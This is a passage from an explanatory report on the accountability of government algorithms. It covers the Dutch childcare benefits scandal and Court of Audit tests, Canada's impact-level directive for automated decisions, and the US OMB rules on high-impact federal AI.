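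The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion in August 2017 after investigating the cases of 232 families. He found that the tax authority had treated them disproportionately harshly and recommended compensation. Unlike the Australian Ombudsman, he got the central point right, but he could not order anyone to pay. The first of these parents received compensation at the end of 2019, after a lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists had spent years forcing the release of documents.

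Unlike Palmen and the Ombudsman, the courts had the power to change how the law was applied. The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 23, 2019, when it ruled that the tax authority could grant part of the benefit and had to weigh the consequences of recovery for the parent. Parliament had not changed the relevant law in the meantime, so the division could have read it this way earlier. In 2021, the division published a review of its own judgments, admitted that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long, and apologised.

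A second inquiry, with stronger powers and covering fraud policy across the benefits system, published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") on February 26, 2024. It again found that cabinet, parliament and courts had all failed, and warned that the same thing could recur because the underlying patterns remained.

Both inquiries avoided blaming only the officials closest to the parents, which would have put those officials in Elish's moral crumple zone. But a finding that every branch failed comes close to the collective responsibility that Thompson distrusted, and it is more useful for explaining the disaster than for deciding who should answer for it.

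### Resignation, immunity and fines

The cabinet of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned on January 15, 2021. Eric Wiebes, a minister who had earlier overseen the tax authority, left at once, and Lodewijk Asscher, a former minister of social affairs, had given up the leadership of the Labour Party the day before. The other ministers stayed on as caretakers. Rutte's party won the election already due in March, and he led the next government too. In Bovens's terms, the forum imposed a real consequence, but voters reversed most of it.

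The finance ministry had itself reported the tax authority to prosecutors in May 2020, on suspicion of discrimination and of extortion by officials. On January 7, 2021, the Public Prosecution Service declined to open a criminal investigation. Its first reason was that the tax authority is part of the State, which is immune from prosecution in the Netherlands. The Supreme Court established this in 1994, in a case about a fuel leak at Volkel air base. The court reasoned that the State acts in the general interest and that ministers answer to parliament for its conduct. The immunity also protects officials who directed the State's conduct as part of their public task. In 2015, the Senate rejected a bill to abolish the immunity.

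Officials can still be prosecuted for crimes of their own, but the prosecutors saw no grounds for suspicion. Extortion by an official requires demanding money while knowing that the person does not owe it. Such knowledge would have been hard to prove when the highest administrative court was ruling that parents did owe the money.

The prosecutors said the matter belonged in the political arena. This is consistent with the Supreme Court's reasoning, which depends on parliament being able to supervise ministers effectively. But here parliament had written the harsh law itself and had not received the documents that showed its effects. Immunity rules out a criminal trial in just the cases where political oversight may also have failed.

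European data protection law lets each country decide whether its regulator may fine public bodies, and the Netherlands allows it. In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality. In April 2022, it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a separate fraud blacklist, which had held the names of about 270,000 people. Staff had instructions to judge the risk of fraud partly by nationality and appearance, and people on the list could be refused a payment plan without knowing why.

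The finance minister, who was legally responsible for the data, paid the fines out of public money. Such fines go to the Dutch treasury, so the payment moved money between state accounts. Officials lost no income, and none of the money went to parents. A fine on a company reduces its profits and may lead its owners to replace the managers, but a ministry has no such owners and can ask parliament for a larger budget.

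The fines had some value because they formally established, in decisions the ministry could have challenged in court, that the tax authority had broken the law and discriminated. A regulator's order to stop using data would protect people more, if it came in time. The tax authority had already stopped using nationality in the model by the time of the first fine.

### Compensation at the end of 2025

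The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and pays each at least €30,000. Parents with greater losses can claim additional damages. The whole operation is expected to cost €11.6 billion, about 1,800 times the two fines combined. The most recent full accounts are in the yearly audit of the finance ministry by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld* (2026).

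By the end of 2025, officials had finished almost all the individual assessments of what parents were owed. The state had written off €1.06 billion in public debts and paid €216 million of parents' arrears to private creditors. Additional damages were the main cause of delay and led the ministry to spend €1.2 billion less on the operation in 2025 than it had budgeted. The ministry opened a new route for these claims that year and still aims to pay everyone by the end of 2027. The finance minister calls the claims the operation's greatest uncertainty, and the Algemene Rekenkamer recognises that risk.

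### What the Court of Audit tests

The Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) had begun examining government algorithms before the cabinet fell. Its first study, published in January 2021, surveyed what ministries used them for and produced an audit framework. The second, *Algoritmes getoetst* ("Algorithms tested"), applied that framework in 2022. It covers simple algorithms as well as complex ones, on the ground that simple ones can affect citizens just as severely, so a system like Robodebt would have been within its scope.

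The framework is a list of things that can go wrong, grouped under four themes:

- **Governance and accountability:** whether the algorithm has a clear purpose, performance targets and someone who monitors it.
- **Data and model:** whether it works as intended, and whether the agency can explain it and has checked the quality of its data.
- **Privacy:** whether the agency has assessed the effects on personal data, tested for discrimination and informed the people concerned.
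- **IT management:** who can get into the system, who can change it, and whether it keeps a record of changes.

For each risk, auditors examine the agency's controls and rate the remaining risk as high, medium or low. The agency has to produce the evidence, and auditors count any control it cannot demonstrate as a weakness.

In 2022, the auditors tested nine algorithms, and six failed to meet the basic requirements. The problems included poor control over performance, possible bias, and the risk of data leaks or unauthorised access.

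In 2025, the Algemene Rekenkamer tested three more models, all used to select people or businesses for closer attention. They belonged to the benefits agency, the tax authority and UWV, which pays unemployment benefits. The resulting report, *Staat van de rijksverantwoording 2024*, accepts that such models can be useful. UWV's model was three times as effective as random checks at detecting people who were to blame for losing their jobs. But the auditors found many uncontrolled risks in privacy and IT management, and the agencies told citizens too little about the models.

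The three models did not directly use characteristics such as ethnicity, but none of the agencies, including the benefits agency at the centre of the scandal, had tested for indirect discrimination. This occurs when a seemingly neutral characteristic, such as a postcode, puts one group at a disadvantage. A high success rate does not rule it out, because it does not show who was wrongly selected. The benefits agency's new model picks out parents who may need help, so an error is less dangerous than it was in the old system.

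In May 2026, the Court of Audit published two more tests, with very different results. Customs uses hundreds of risk profiles to select shipments of military goods, and of civilian goods with military uses, for inspection. The auditors checked 50 risks and found that Customs met none of the standards for IT management. An unauthorised person could alter a profile, and nobody could trace who had done it. Customs also could not show that the profiles worked. Several of those examined had produced one hit or none in 2024, and another was set up wrongly. When staff evaluated profiles, they counted hits and inspections but did not look at what the inspectors had found.

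The police did better with iTrechter, a system that searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns of suspicious behaviour. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, on the justice ministry, covers its use by a team that patrols main roads. The police fully or partly controlled most of the 48 risks tested. A public prosecutor must approve each profile before use, and the profile expires within a year. Officers decide which hits to follow up, and they cannot use their powers on the basis of a single hit. The prosecutor is outside the police team and reviews the profile itself, which may affect thousands of drivers, so this check does not depend on an officer noticing an error in one car's result.

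The police, however, never carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law requires, and they do not track what happens after a hit across all their teams. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of answers to parliament, added that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. For about half the profiles examined, the police had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data, so prosecutors had approved profiles without seeing a full justification.

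### What an auditor without a veto achieves

The Court of Audit can publish its findings, make recommendations and check on progress a year later, but it cannot switch off an algorithm. It can also lodge a formal objection against a minister, which it regards as a serious step, and parliament cannot formally discharge ministers of responsibility for the year until the Court has approved the government's accounts. Beyond that, it depends on parliament. When members asked what should be done about weak IT security at the justice ministry, the Court replied that it was up to them to question the minister about progress.

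Agencies respond, but slowly. After the 2025 test, the benefits agency drew up a plan to improve its IT and meet privacy requirements. A year later, the auditors reported that the work would take several more years. The police have been trying for five years to replace iTrechter's outdated software. The interior minister adopted common rules for IT management across government in early 2025, about eight years after the Court of Audit first raised the problem. In all these cases, the agency could keep using its systems while it worked on them.

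Pressure from parliament does not always help. In June 2025, the House of Representatives attached conditions to its discharge of the justice minister, who failed to meet the two concerning delays in criminal cases. The Algemene Rekenkamer considered a formal objection but held off while it waited for a new plan.

Such an auditor mainly fills gaps in knowledge. Once it publishes a test showing that an agency skipped a discrimination check, a minister can no longer claim not to have known. But it tests only a handful of systems a year. In 2024, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* covered 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. Thirty of those in use or development were high-risk, and the organisations had made no risk assessment for nine of them.

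### The algorithm register

The government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022 so that citizens, journalists and supervisors could see which algorithms agencies use. No law required agencies to fill it in, and only about 5 per cent of the AI systems reported in the 2024 inventory were in the register.

Even a complete register may omit information that an affected person needs. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records from registers and inventories covering 72 countries, including the Netherlands. The forms that agencies fill in usually have a field for a description of the system but rarely for its risks, its legal basis, any outside evaluation or how to appeal, and even a conscientious official will leave out information that the form has no field for.

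*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one entry in a Dutch city's register with eight people from the municipality, ombudsman offices and civil society groups. The entry covers Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. It lists the data and laws that Avola uses, explains how to complain and stresses that a caseworker makes the final decision. It does not describe the conditions in which caseworkers decide, such as time pressure or whether they must justify departing from the software's advice.

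The entry also records that the city had assessed data protection and fundamental rights, but only with the word "yes", and it omits the findings and the names of those who took part. The researchers obtained the rights assessment from the city. Staff had answered the question about how the city measured Avola's errors by writing that errors were too marginal to quantify. An ombudsman or lawyer who obtained the document through a freedom of information request would therefore still lack the evidence to challenge the system. Complaints go back to the caseworker responsible, and if nobody analyses them together, a fault that affects many people can look like a series of unrelated mistakes.

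Rotterdam's municipal auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear who the city's register was meant to inform. De Troya and colleagues suggest designing registers for ombudsmen, journalists and campaign groups, who have the skills to use technical information on citizens' behalf. They also cite Nieuwenhuizen (2025), who found that filling in a register can make an agency more disciplined, because staff have to list their algorithms and consider the risks. In Avola's case, this process had not produced an error rate.

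## Canada's directive: more approval as the stakes rise

Canada's federal government does more of its checking before launch than the Dutch Court of Audit, which mostly tests algorithms that agencies already use. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. A department must assess each system's likely impact on people, and a higher impact requires more outside review, more human involvement and a more senior approver. The directive is a binding policy rather than a law passed by Parliament. It comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that sets management rules for departments.

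The official who must comply is normally an assistant deputy minister, the senior civil servant in charge of the programme that will use the system. This official must complete and publish the impact assessment, have the system tested for bias, monitor its results and consult lawyers from the start. The directive therefore names a responsible person in advance, as Thompson recommended. The Government of Canada last amended the directive on June 24, 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

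### From answers to an impact level

Departments measure impact with an online questionnaire. According to the May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover topics such as how the algorithm works, whom a decision affects and whether it is reversible. The mitigation questions cover precautions such as consultations, audit trails and privacy protection.

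The points for risk make up the raw score, R, and the points for mitigation make up M. If M is below 80 per cent of its maximum, which means below 62 points, the final score is R. If M is 62 or more, the department deducts 15 per cent, and the final score is 0.85 × R. The final score as a percentage of 169 gives the level:

- **Level I** (little or no impact): 0 to 25 per cent
- **Level II** (moderate impact): 26 to 50 per cent
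- **Level III** (high impact): 51 to 75 per cent
- **Level IV** (very high impact): 76 to 100 per cent

The table lists the requirements for each level. It follows the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft of the 2025 amendments, so some of the final wording may differ. The number of reviewers comes from the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

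| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, with separate reports |
| Possible reviewers | None | Experts from any level of government, academics, researchers from non-governmental organisations, hired specialists or an official advisory board | As Level II | As Level II, but government experts must come from a few bodies such as Statistics Canada |
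| Notice to the public | Plain-language notice wherever the service is offered | As Level I | As Level I, with directions to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works in general | Also individual reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human involvement | The system can decide alone, but staff check quality and can override it | As Level I | A human reviews the output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
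| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top civil servant | Treasury Board |

The bottom row has changed since the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, under which nobody had to approve a system at Level I or II. That covered every system that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) had assessed. IRCC's reply to parliament, *CIMM* (2023), lists seven published assessments, all at Level II. Most of the tools sorted applications or approved routine ones, so a moderate score is plausible, but the department scored them itself.

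Approval by a more senior official does not guarantee a better-informed decision. The Treasury Board is a cabinet committee, like the Australian one that approved Robodebt from summaries. At Level IV, however, ministers can also use two independent expert reports, which the Australian committee did not have.

### How one answer can change the level

Suppose a department wants software to assess applications for a disability benefit and refuse those it predicts do not qualify. The scores in this example are invented, but the maximums are real.

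| Risk area | Maximum | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 55 | 27 |
| **Total** | **169** | **88** |

A score of 88 is 52 per cent of the maximum, which puts the software at Level III. A human must make each final decision, and the deputy head must approve the system.

Now suppose 4 of the 88 points come from a question about how long the effects of a decision last, and the lowest answer scores zero. The project team has never studied what happens to applicants after a refusal, so it does not know the answer. Under the instructions, a department that does not know an answer should choose the lowest-scoring option. The total falls to 84, or 49.7 per cent, and the software drops to Level II. At that level, it can refuse people without a human decision, and the assistant deputy minister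 who runs the programme can approve it.

This instruction rewards departments for not knowing an answer, even when officials had a duty to find out. Scoring unknown answers at the maximum would give departments a reason to investigate.

The deduction for mitigation can have a larger effect. With 61 mitigation points, the software keeps its score of 88 and stays at Level III, but one more point reduces the score to 74.8, or 44 per cent, and moves it to Level II. A system with 149 of the 169 risk points could drop from Level IV, the highest, to Level III and no longer need the Treasury Board's approval.

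The deduction may be hard to earn. In an assessment from IRCC (2023), one immigration tool had a raw score of 52 and earned 35 points for mitigation, but its final score was still 52. The assessment also said the department might keep the tool's rules secret to protect the immigration system.

### Who checks the score

The department that wants a system scores it itself, much as US agencies decide which of their own uses are high-impact. It must complete the questionnaire early in the design and again before launch, to confirm that the answers match the system it built. The Treasury Board's staff, the Secretariat, maintain the questionnaire and oversee compliance. Under the 2024 draft, the Chief Information Officer of Canada can recommend actions to departments, but the draft mentions no power to suspend a system.

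The peer reviewer is the main check on the score. Reviewers begin by comparing the department's answers with its documents and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has addressed them. But Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores a system at Level I avoids the reviewer, who is the person most likely to notice the error.

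One Level I system helps manage work on Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, by looking for claims where a recalculation would change nothing. The tool scored 30 in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* and needed neither a peer review nor a notice to the public. Officers would still recalculate a claim if the client asked about it, but a client whose claim the tool had wrongly passed over might not know to ask. The 2024 draft partly fixes this by requiring a notice at every level.

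At Level II and above, the department chooses its own reviewer, who may be a federal colleague or a paid contractor. The peer review guide says that payment and institutional ties can create conflicts of interest, and it requires reviewers to disclose them. It also advises departments to choose someone from outside and warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for a tool that sorts applications to extend a visit to Canada lists the reviewer as Shared Services Canada, a separate agency that provides IT within the same government.

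Reviewers may examine the department's evidence without repeating its tests. Their report goes to the assistant deputy minister, who must consider it before launch but can reject its recommendations. Peer reviewers can therefore supply knowledge the department lacks, but they cannot stop the system. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, which gives journalists and members of parliament a chance to question it beforehand. The department does not have to publish its response to the review.

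The directive does more to limit suppliers' secrecy. When a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it, for example during an investigation or a court case.

### Tools that only assist an officer

In the housing benefit example, the agency avoided an impact assessment by classing its fraud score as advice. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* rules out that argument. The directive applies when a system contributes to a decision at any stage, even if an officer makes the final decision. Risk scores, recommendations and summaries of a client's file all count as contributions.

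The directive covers simple rules as well as AI, so unlike the Australian AI policy it could apply to a scheme like Robodebt. The guide excludes systems that only automate calculations or apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age. The stronger argument is that Robodebt would be within scope, because it matched data about individuals and replaced the judgement of investigators. But a department might have argued that dividing a yearly income by 26 was just a calculation, and the department would have been the first to decide whether the directive applied.

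These boundaries are hard to apply. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* includes four immigration tools, one of them for study permits, that assign applications to officers. The immigration department says they need no assessment because they neither make nor recommend decisions. Yet they use rules that officers developed, and the scope guide treats rules based on officers' experience and judgement as a sign that a system is covered. Coverage depends on whether assigning a file is part of deciding it, as it would be, for instance, if some groups of applications received closer scrutiny than others.

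Another tool gathers information about applications into a spreadsheet for officers. The department says the tool has no rules and makes no recommendations, but lists its assessment as "in progress". The scope guide covers tools that present information from several sources to an officer. A third system approves some electronic travel authorisations by itself. It needs no assessment unless it changes significantly, because the department built it before the requirement began.

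The directive does not cover some bodies. The largest gap is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefits. The agency, Canada's counterpart to the Dutch tax authority, could therefore use a risk model without following these rules. National security systems are also exempt, though the government encourages departments to comply as far as they safely can.

Covered departments can ask a central review board to waive a particular requirement. The assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer must first approve the request. A waiver leaves a record, unlike a mistaken decision that a tool is out of scope.

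### Few published assessments, many registered systems

In *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye (2024) counted 22 published assessments as of August 2024. Nearly half came from the immigration department. Departments have since published at least three more, covering inspections of employers of temporary foreign workers, facial recognition for passports and a virtual assistant for federal pay.

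In November 2025, the government launched its first federal AI register, with more than 400 systems from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Twenty-five assessments would equal about 6 per cent of the systems registered. That percentage does not measure how many departments broke the rules, because the register includes experiments, unfinished projects and tools that play no part in decisions about people, and the directive also covers some software that does not count as AI.

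Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries in the register. They found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use, 44 per cent were in development and 39 per cent were in production. Systems for internal use can still affect the public. Border officials, for example, have a search tool that flags high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register.

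The entries describe the technology and its expected benefits in more detail than the work involved in using it. About a quarter do not specify what data the system uses. Few explain how staff learn to interpret its output or what they should do when it is wrong. Some describe a system as a pilot, but others mention expected accuracy or speed and not possible errors. Das and colleagues conclude that the register makes AI look like a reliable tool, even though some of these systems help make decisions that people may need to contest.

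Das and colleagues studied the register's entries and not the systems, so their evidence cannot show that staff lack training or that a tool performs badly, but it does show that an outsider cannot learn either from the register. The fields they list include the developer, the data sources and the expected results, but not the impact level or the official who approved the system. Adding these two fields and a link to any assessment would let readers see which systems a department had treated as outside the directive.

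The government assembled this register from existing records and calls it an early version. It consulted the public between January and March 2026, and promised that an improved version would be ready by the end of the year and would cover accountability, quality checks and bias. In June, the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026) reported substantial progress.

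### Proportionate rules and unused penalties

The government argues that safeguards should be proportionate to the possible harm, so it grades its rules. Canadian administrative law already applies this principle by requiring a fairer procedure when a decision matters more to the person concerned. Applying the same rules to every system would use up scarce experts' time on harmless ones. The government also exempts research so that departments can experiment without an undue burden. Proportionality is a good reason to have levels, but levels also make the initial score matter more, because a low score removes several safeguards at once.

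Departments have little reason to fear a penalty for getting the score wrong. Under the 2023 version of the directive, the Treasury Board could respond to a breach with any measure the Financial Administration Act allowed, and a separate framework set out consequences for institutions and individuals. The 2024 draft deleted the section on consequences, although the act and the framework exist independently of it.

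In September 2023, a member of parliament asked whether any department or official had broken the directive and what the consequences had been. IRCC replied that nobody there had been found in breach and that it had scored perfectly for compliance in a government management review. The reply did not describe any independent test of the seven assessments, so the absence of reported breaches may only reflect a lack of close checking.

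The directive gives people no new right to compensation when a system wrongly refuses them. The department must tell them how to challenge the decision, and the 2024 draft adds that the ways to do so must be timely, effective and easy to use. It also requires departments to record complaints and staff overrides, and to use those records to correct faults. If they do, one successful challenge could help other people with the same problem, which rarely happened under Robodebt.

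## The US federal rules: a board, a Chief AI Officer and a signature

In Canada, the greater a system's possible effects, the more senior the people who approve it. The US federal rules instead encourage agencies to let trained officials accept an AI system's risks at the "lowest appropriate level". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, writes these rules. The current ones are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum that OMB issued on April 3 of that year and numbered M-25-21. It replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and kept much of its structure.

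M-25-21 applies to executive agencies, including independent regulators, but not to AI in national security systems. Its main safeguards cover only "high-impact" AI, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow them. AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes 15 kinds of use are high-impact, such as identifying criminal suspects, assessing foreign nationals who want to enter the country and detecting benefit fraud.

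### Who does what

Each of the roughly two dozen largest agencies must have an AI governance board. Its chair is an official at the level of deputy secretary, usually a department's second-in-command, and its vice-chair is the Chief AI Officer. Its members come from offices such as IT, budget, law, privacy and civil rights. The board coordinates AI policy, but OMB does not require it to approve individual systems or meet at set intervals. The 2024 rules required the full board to meet at least twice a year and suggested a seat for the agency's inspector general, but OMB dropped both provisions in 2025. Agencies can still add oversight of their own. At the Department of Transportation, the board receives reports from a committee that reviews safety, rights and security, according to *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*, an article on the federal technology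 news site FedScoop.

The Chief AI Officer sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, arranges independent reviews, oversees compliance and maintains the agency's inventory of AI uses. The officer can at any time reverse a colleague's decision that a use is not high-impact. Agencies must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. OMB makes agencies and their Chief AI Officers responsible for ensuring this happens, but does not say who prevails if the officer and a programme's managers disagree.

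Before an agency uses a high-impact system, someone in the agency who did not help develop it reviews the impact assessment and notes any concerns or gaps. These comments go into the file and to the official who will accept the risk, who then signs the assessment. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the system's "mission outcome". For a fraud model, that would probably be the head of the benefit programme.

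Operators, the staff who act on the system's output, must receive training specific to the system, and the agency must provide human oversight suited to the use. The memo does not require a panel or anyone else to approve each arrest or each stopped benefit.

### The seven minimum practices

For every high-impact use, the agency must:

1. **Test the system before deployment.** If the supplier won't share the code or data, the agency can query the system and observe its outputs, or give the supplier test data and obtain the results.
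2. **Complete an impact assessment.** This covers the system's purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. It also contains the reviewer's comments and the signed risk acceptance.
3. **Monitor it in use** for declining performance and harmful effects.
4. **Train the operators** and assess their work.
5. **Provide human oversight,** with a fail-safe where practicable.
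6. **Offer a timely human review and an appeal** to people affected by a decision, when appropriate.
7. **Invite feedback** from users and the public, where appropriate.

For AI that affected people's rights, OMB's 2024 rules also required agencies to tell people when AI had led to a decision against them, such as a denied benefit, and to let them choose a human alternative where practicable. Agencies also had to test whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups, much like the check for indirect discrimination that three Dutch agencies had skipped. Under the 2025 rules, agencies must still look for unlawful discrimination, but the rules no longer specify that test.

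Two federal documents from 2026 relate to M-25-21, but neither changes the seven practices. The Office of Personnel Management's August 27 memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), interprets the rules for recruitment and states that M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict. An executive order of September 29 tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

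### What the signature settles

Suppose the agency in the housing benefit example were American. Its fraud score would be on OMB's list, because it detects benefit fraud and affects whether people stay eligible. The impact assessment would include the test showing that most of the flagged people with irregular wages were honest. The independent reviewer might write that the model should not run until the supplier had fixed the problem. The programme director, who has a savings target, would read the comment but could still sign.

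This is an improvement on the original story, because the warning and the director's signature are now in the same file, so the director cannot claim ignorance. But the reviewer who knows about the problem still cannot stop the system. OMB's 2024 rules required the independent review to ensure that the system worked as intended and that its expected benefits outweighed its risks, and agencies had to build that review into a formal release or oversight process. Under the 2025 rules, the reviewer only has to identify concerns. OMB requires an agency to stop using AI whose risks it cannot properly mitigate, but the person judging whether the mitigation is adequate may be the one who wants the system.

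### The "principal basis" test

None of these safeguards apply if the agency decides that a system is not high-impact. Under OMB's rules, a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the safeguards merely by adding an approver. But OMB notes in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in one of the listed categories without its output being a principal basis for the decision.

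The list of presumed uses covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action, so the agency still has to decide whether its AI meets that test. The 2024 definitions used the same phrase, but at that time OMB presumed that AI was safety-impacting if an agency used it to "control or significantly influence" outcomes in a listed area. A fraud score that a reviewer treats as one piece of evidence could significantly influence a decision without being its principal basis.

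OMB also changed who can take a system off the presumed list. In 2024, only the Chief AI Officer could do so, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now an "appropriate agency official" can decide and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The main text of OMB's memo says the Chief AI Officer reports the decision to OMB on request, but a table at the end lists annual reporting. The agency must still publish a summary and its reasons.

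OPM's hiring memo shows how much AI use the test can exclude. OPM generally does not treat AI that screens résumés and summarises candidates as high-impact if an official reviews the underlying documents and bases the decision on them. It applies similar reasoning to AI that scores and ranks applicants, if an official can trace each score to the hiring criteria and the applicant's own answers. OPM bases the classification on which judgement actually justifies the decision. If officials merely ratify the AI's output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact even if its procedures describe a review.

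This is a better test than asking whether a human clicked "approve". But an agency classifies a system before launch, when it does not yet know how carefully its staff will review the output. If it assumes that they will review it properly, it no longer has to do the M-25-21 monitoring that could prove it wrong. OPM partly compensates by requiring enough sampling to establish that the output is accurate, and agencies that use its optional template commit to reconsidering if audits find that the reviews aren't working. The official must also read the whole application, which uses up much of the time the software was meant to save. Matthias made the same point about checking every diagnosis a machine makes.

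Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could weigh heavily in a hiring decision and still escape the safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM, by contrast, complains in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies were reading the high-impact standard too cautiously while taking an average of 87 days to hire someone.

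### Agencies classify their own systems

The 2025 government-wide inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Agencies labelled 12 per cent of the uses high-impact, compared with roughly 16 per cent under the older labels in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies presumed that another 110 uses were high-impact, then decided that they were not. If agencies had labelled those uses high-impact too, the share would have been about 15 per cent.

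The Department of Health and Human Services labelled two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, or less than 1 per cent, compared with 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* describes several systems that lost their earlier labels. One, involving the software company Palantir, extracts information from notices about children whom border authorities have separated from their parents. The department listed it as safety-impacting in 2024, but now argues that the tool only pulls out data and that its output is not a principal basis for any decision. Anex-Ries objected that officials had justified the change in two sentences.

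A second system handles the hundreds of reports that arrive each day about the safety of children released from the department's care. In 2024, the department described a tool that would recommend which reports to read first. The similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. The lower classification may be right if the tool has changed, but if it hasn't, a child may be harmed while their report waits to be read, without anyone having made a formal decision. The inventory doesn't show whether the tool changed, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

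Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether a system is part of the decision-making process. Canada's directive already uses this test. The test covers more harmless tools, but Canada can put them at a low level, whereas the US rules have only one threshold. An American official who doubts that a minor tool needs all seven practices therefore has a strong incentive to keep it below that threshold.

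OMB also excludes systems that only follow rules written by humans, as the 2024 rules did. The memo therefore would not cover Robodebt's formula, however many people it affected. A small statistical model trained on old case files is covered, because OMB treats no system as too simple to count as AI.

### Promotion, waivers and pilots

The Chief AI Officer has to promote AI and also decide when its safeguards can be waived. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) presents these officers as advocates for AI instead of people "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". MeriTalk, another news site on government technology, reported the full phrase as "change agents and AI advocates". The 2024 rules also gave the officer both jobs but put more emphasis on managing risk. In some agencies, the officer has a third interest because they also run the department's IT. When FedScoop reviewed the agencies'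 plans in 2025, the chief information officers of Homeland Security and of Housing and Urban Development were also the Chief AI Officers.

The officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system. This requires a written finding, based on a risk assessment, that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it, but OMB does not have to agree in advance. The agency publishes a summary.

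Pilots are easier to exempt. A pilot is exempt from all seven practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it, although the agency should still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. A pilot that wrongly stops benefits for 500 people harms them as much as a full launch would. The 2024 exemptions covered only AI that an agency used to evaluate a possible purchase or to meet the requirements, for example in controlled tests.

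### Why the owner of the mission should sign

There is a serious case for letting the head of a programme accept the risk, because this person knows what the system is for and can compare the harm from its errors with the harm from doing without it. At Veterans Affairs, where AI helps staff review colonoscopy results and breast exams, delaying a good tool could lead to missed cancers. A compliance officer who will be blamed for a bad approval but not for a slow one may give too little weight to the harm from delay. The "three lines" model also assigns the risk to the programme head.

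Sending every decision to the top would not necessarily improve the decisions either. A deputy secretary with hundreds of systems to approve would soon rely on summaries, as the Australian ministers did with Robodebt. OMB argues that delegation allows swift action "with sufficient guardrails in place", and the signature at least identifies who accepted the risk.

These arguments depend on how an agency defines the mission. A signature from Mark Withnell, the manager who advanced Robodebt despite a legal warning, would have identified a responsible official but would not have protected any debtor. The case for the mission owner is strongest when the official's targets include limiting the number of people wrongly harmed as well as saving money.

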